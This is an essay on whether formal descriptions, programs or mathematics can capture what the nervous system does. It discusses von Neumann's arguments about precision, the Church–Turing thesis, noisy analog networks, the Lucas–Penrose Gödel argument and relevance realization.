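Von Neumann considered whether a formal language can express what the nervous system does in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. On his reading of McCulloch and Pitts's work on nets of idealised neurons, if anyone can describe a way of behaving completely and unambiguously in words, some finite net can behave in that way. So if someone can specify exactly what a nervous system does, a mechanism could do it too. But the result is of little use if the description would be impossibly long.

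Von Neumann's example was recognising shapes. It is easy to describe how an animal might class any two straight-sided triangles together. The description gets longer and vaguer as we add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or with only shading and no outline. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people recognise. A driver can see a traffic light in fog, in a child's drawing, or in three coloured buttons on a coat. Von Neumann thought nobody could define this general ability in any practical amount of space. He suggested that the simplest way to say what counts as a visual likeness might be to describe the connections of the visual brain.

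In the 1960s mathematicians made the idea of a simplest description exact. They defined the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s as the length of the shortest program, also written in 0s and 1s, that prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of length *n* but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a thousand strings have a program more than ten digits shorter.

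The brain's wiring is probably not as irregular as that, because it grows from a genome of about three billion letters, far fewer than the brain has connections. But a description that started from the genome would also have to cover the chemistry of growth and everything the eyes had seen. Programs that recognise objects in photographs give von Neumann's suggestion some support. Engineers adjust millions of connection strengths until such a program gets its examples right, instead of writing a definition of a cat for it. The list of strengths is then the only exact statement of what the program counts as a cat.

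The visual brain can be described formally, because a complete wiring diagram is a formal description. Von Neumann called it "logical mysticism" to suppose that a particular behaviour might defy description altogether. He wanted a new logic for complicated systems that would account for how many steps a chain of reasoning has and how often a step goes wrong. In *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, Istrail and Marcus describe this as an unfinished programme to unite the mathematics of separate steps with the mathematics of continuous change.

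### Why the brain cannot do long sums

Von Neumann argued in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), published after his death, that the language of the brain is not the language of mathematics. He based this on how nerves carry numbers.

A nerve fibre signals pressure by its rate of firing, which might be 125 spikes a second when the pressure is high and 71 when it is lower. This notation is very inefficient. A computer can write any number up to a million with 20 binary digits, whereas a nerve that counted to a million in spikes, at 200 a second, would need about 83 minutes. But the notation is robust to errors. If one spike in a hundred goes missing, the number changes by 1%, whereas if the first digit of 4,071 goes missing, the number becomes 71.

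The fibres von Neumann considered fire between 50 and 200 times a second, so he estimated that their messages are precise to two or three decimal digits at most. Computers in the 1950s worked with ten or twelve digits because errors grow during a calculation. If a machine multiplies a series of numbers and each multiplication is off by 1% in the same direction, the result after *N* steps is wrong by a factor of 1.01ᴺ. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about √*N* per cent.

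| Multiplications in a row | Error if all steps err the same way | Typical error if steps err at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 170% | 10% |

Von Neumann worried more about calculations in which later steps magnify earlier errors. If each of 425 steps enlarges the existing error by 5%, the error grows about a billionfold (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹). A machine that starts with twelve correct digits then finishes with three, and one that starts with three finishes with none.

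John von Neumann concluded that the brain must get its results in few steps. His example was the retina, which reorganises the image considerably before it reaches the optic nerve but uses only three successive synapses to do so. Mathematics as people write it depends on long chains of exact steps, so he thought the brain's own methods must be very different. "When we talk mathematics, we may be discussing a *secondary* language," he wrote, built on the one the nervous system really uses. He compared this to a program that makes one computer imitate another.

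The argument is sound for long calculations in which nothing corrects the errors. But a driver can stay in lane for an hour by making thousands of small corrections, because each look at the road reveals whatever error has built up. Averaging also reduces error. If a hundred fibres carry the same message with independent errors, their average is ten times as accurate as one fibre. The retina is also a special case, since signals in the cortex travel in loops and can pass through the same cells many times.

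The linguist Mark Liberman makes a related criticism in *Brain Wars* (2016). Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, quoted von Neumann's passage in 1958 and inferred that brains require "a different kind of mathematics, primarily statistical in nature". Liberman thinks Rosenblatt was right about statistics but finds it ironic that he relied on the small number of steps. The successful descendants of Rosenblatt's network pass signals through many layers, and their connection strengths result from millions or billions of earlier steps.

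### Neither digital nor analogue

Von Neumann showed at most that the brain does not use the mathematics people write on paper. This does not mean that mathematics cannot describe the brain, as people sometimes conclude, because an equation can describe something that calculates nothing, such as a falling stone. Von Neumann's own account of nerve messages was mathematical, and he suggested that correlations between fibres might carry further information.

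In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar also conclude that the brain needs its own mathematics, but they think it computes. Digital computation needs strings of digits, and analogue computation needs continuous signals. The rate of a spike train can rise or fall by degrees, like a continuous signal, but the train consists of separate spikes. Piccinini and Bahar therefore hold that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analogue. In a later discussion, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini adds that the rules of neural computation depend on features that other materials could share, such as the frequency and timing of spikes.

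An experimenter can turn a spike train into digits by dividing a recording into milliseconds and writing 1 for each millisecond that contains a spike and 0 for each that does not. Piccinini and Bahar can accept this without giving up their view, because the experimenter chose the milliseconds and the next neuron need not respond to them as units. They argue that theories of the mind should not assume that brains work like ordinary computers. A modified form of computational functionalism is compatible with that view.

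### Predicting, understanding and reproducing

When someone says that no formal language could capture what the nervous system does, "capture" can mean at least three things. A description might *predict* what a nervous system will do next, help people *understand* why it does so, or enable someone to *reproduce* the process itself and not just simulate it.

A person can predict, explain, describe or reproduce a system without doing all four. People used tables to predict tides long before anyone understood what caused them. Darwin's theory explains why animals have eyes but could not have predicted which animals would evolve. Parents reproduce the same kind of nervous system without describing it. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predict the speed of a nerve impulse well, but solving them does not produce an impulse.

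Von Neumann's remark about visual likeness concerns understanding. Nobody could grasp a description as complicated as the visual brain, however accurately it predicted what people see. His argument about precision, and Piccinini and Bahar's about spikes, concern which kind of mathematics would help us understand the brain. None of these arguments implies that prediction or reproduction is impossible, but some philosophers, mathematicians and biologists make stronger claims.

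### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

People who think that a computer could do anything a brain does often cite the Church–Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can do anything that a person can do by an *effective method*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without any insight, and it reaches its result in finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example.

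In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing argued for the Church-Turing thesis partly from the limits of such a person, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance. The evidence for the thesis is very strong, but the thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following rules, and it implies nothing about how that person's neurons work.

A physical version of the Church–Turing thesis would matter for brains. Its modest form is that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and its bold form is that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of every physical system. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends only the modest form. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three physical versions and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of them is true. They cite a 1981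 proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can start in a state that a Turing machine can calculate and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. Whether such a starting state could occur in nature is still unknown.

If a process like that did occur in the brain, no program could predict it exactly, but it would still have a formal description, since the wave equation can be written on one line. Evidence that the brain does something uncomputable would therefore count against the claim that a program can predict the brain exactly, but not against the claim that mathematics can describe it.

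Conversely, if the bold version is true, a program that predicts a given brain exists in principle, but people may never be able to write it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base their case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* on the claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state such a program would need, because a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both.

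Landgrebe and Smith add that statistics from the past may not help. In one of their examples, a gamble multiplies a person's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Suppose four people each start with $100, play twice, and between them get the four possible sequences of results. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money, and the typical player loses more with each further round. An average over many players is therefore a bad guide to what will happen to one player, and Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is similar.

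Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure 10²⁶ particles. But prediction requires this only if that much detail matters, and simulations of the fly's brain have predicted some simple reactions from little more than its wiring. The objection is much stronger against predicting what a particular person will think tomorrow. It is weaker against artificial general intelligence, which is their target, because a program can match an ability without modelling the brain of anyone who has it.

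### Continuous quantities and noise

Another argument against formal description is that voltages and chemical concentrations seem to vary continuously, and the infinitely many digits of a continuous quantity can in theory add computing power. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes how the power of an artificial neural network depends on its connection strengths. If they are whole numbers, the network can do no more than a machine with a fixed number of states, such as a traffic signal's controller. If they are fractions, it can simulate any Turing machine. If they can be any real number, some networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

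The extra power comes from information stored in the digits of a connection strength. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose that the *k*th binary digit of a connection strength *w* between 0 and 1 is 1 if the *k*th program stops and 0 if it does not. A network could read the digits one at a time. It doubles *w*, and the first digit is 1 if the result is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts that digit and doubles again to get the next one. By repeating these steps, the network could work out whether any given program stops.

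Noise prevents this, because each doubling also doubles any error in *w*. An error of one part in a thousand grows to about the size of the answer after ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At von Neumann's two or three decimal digits of precision, a network could read only about six to ten binary digits, which an ordinary program could store in a short table. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) explains that limiting the precision of such a network reduces it to a machine with finitely many states.

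Noise can further limit what a network can compute. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) cites a 1999 result by Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag that networks with common kinds of noise cannot do everything a finite-state machine can. For example, a machine with only two states can track whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even, but a network will eventually get the answer wrong if noise has some chance of flipping its state at every step.

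These theorems are about idealised networks, but the reason they hold applies to any system that has to get its answers from noisy quantities. Continuity is therefore a poor reason to think that the brain can do something no program could.

Random fluctuations in neurons are a better reason to doubt that anyone could predict every spike than to doubt that a formal language can describe what the nervous system does. When a neuron is very close to its threshold, a tiny fluctuation decides whether it fires, and later events can magnify the difference. Nobody can predict when a rod in the retina will signal a photon that never arrived, but physiologists have measured how often this happens. A formal description can include the probability of such an event even though its timing is unpredictable.

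### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known argument that no program could match the human mind starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and a machine can check each derivation. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. For any consistent system *F* that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that in effect states "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it proves *G*, which amounts to the denial of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Since *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

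The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem against mechanism in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose later developed the argument:

1. Suppose that a program could prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its theorems would then be those of some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence *G*.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the program cannot.
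5. So no program can prove exactly what the mathematician can.

The third premise is the weak one. The mathematician can see only that *if F is consistent*, then *G* is true, and *F* can usually prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. People may know this about simple systems of arithmetic, but a system that matched everything a human mathematician could prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it contained a contradiction. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a system that reproduced their actual judgements might well be inconsistent.

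The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" to illustrate why a limit like Gödel's need not make anyone superior. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true and say so, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. That doesn't show that other people's minds work in a way that Lucas's cannot.

Lucas and Penrose had a broader appeal because many people think that finding a proof takes a kind of insight that following rules cannot supply. That view is now much harder to defend. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the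 late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described those proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both have versions that a proof-checking program can verify.

These results undermine the claim that only something like a human mind could find the proofs, but they do not refute the argument from Gödel. A theorem that a program can check is a theorem of some formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could prove such theorems. A machine's proof is as much a proof as a person's, just as a calculator's sum is a real sum, so computers now reproduce the same kind of ability to find proofs. Whether a machine experiences anything when it finds a proof is a separate question.

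Penrose concluded that the brain depends on a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum physics. He hoped that physicists would eventually find a theory of this process, which would presumably be mathematical. A formal language could therefore describe the brain even if he were right that no program could simulate it.

### Turning a situation into a problem

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that algorithms cannot fully capture what any organism does, even a bacterium. They think that before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is. At a junction, the driver might need to attend to the signal, a ball rolling into the road, a siren, or a passenger who has gone quiet. Nothing in the scene is labelled as relevant. The argument runs roughly as follows:

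1. An algorithm can work on a problem only if someone has already specified the goal, the possible actions and the features that count.
2. In the open world, nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter, and the relevant features have no common property that would pick them out.
3. An algorithm for choosing the relevant features would need its own specification of what counts, and so on without end.
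4. Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.
5. So they do not do it by following an algorithm, and no algorithm can capture the process completely.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program could imitate the process, but they think the imitation would always leave something out. They believe relevance depends on having one's own goals, which an organism has because it must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive.

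They have identified a real difficulty. Rules of thumb do not remove it, because an agent has to recognise what sort of situation it is in before it can choose a rule. But the endless series of specifications in the third step arises only if the organism must choose its frame by applying a further procedure. An organism's body already limits which features of a situation matter to it. In one of their own examples, water is a thick syrup to a single-celled paramecium and a thin fluid to a porpoise, because the two differ so much in size. Neither has to work out which property of water matters to it, because evolution settled this by shaping their bodies, so no further specification is needed.

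The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. Even if nobody can write a theory of what is relevant to every organism in every situation, it may still be possible to describe how one particular organism picks out what is relevant to it. The description need only cover how the organism's receptors respond and what happens inside it afterwards, not everything in the world that might matter. A new kind of danger can affect the driver only through light, sound or some other signal that reaches the nervous system. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that organisms change, and that a cell can develop new receptors. The description would then have to cover how the organism changes, which makes it longer and prediction harder, but does not make it impossible.

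Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem, but Gödel proved his theorem for precisely defined systems, and they have no comparable proof for organisms. Engineers have turned parts of the theory into algorithms. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates relevance realisation into computational principles for organising large amounts of information, so that what a system attends to changes with its task and what it has learned. This does not refute Jaeger and colleagues, who expected such imitations to be possible, but it does mean that anyone who claims that something is missing from them should specify what it is.

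Part of their answer is the organism's need to keep itself alive. Like Bishop and Nasuto's argument that an ordinary robot has nothing at stake, this claim concerns whether a machine can do the same kind of thing as an organism. If it is true, even a program that predicted every movement of a bacterium would not be doing what the bacterium does. But this difference between machines and organisms would not limit what mathematics can describe.

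Whether a copy of the nervous system would have the same kind of experiences depends on which of the levels that Chandaria and colleagues distinguish determines experience. If it is computation, running the right description would be enough to produce a percept, even if the description were too long for anyone to understand. If it is the metabolism of living cells, engineers could use a description that predicts every spike in the driver's brain to build a machine that still does not see red.
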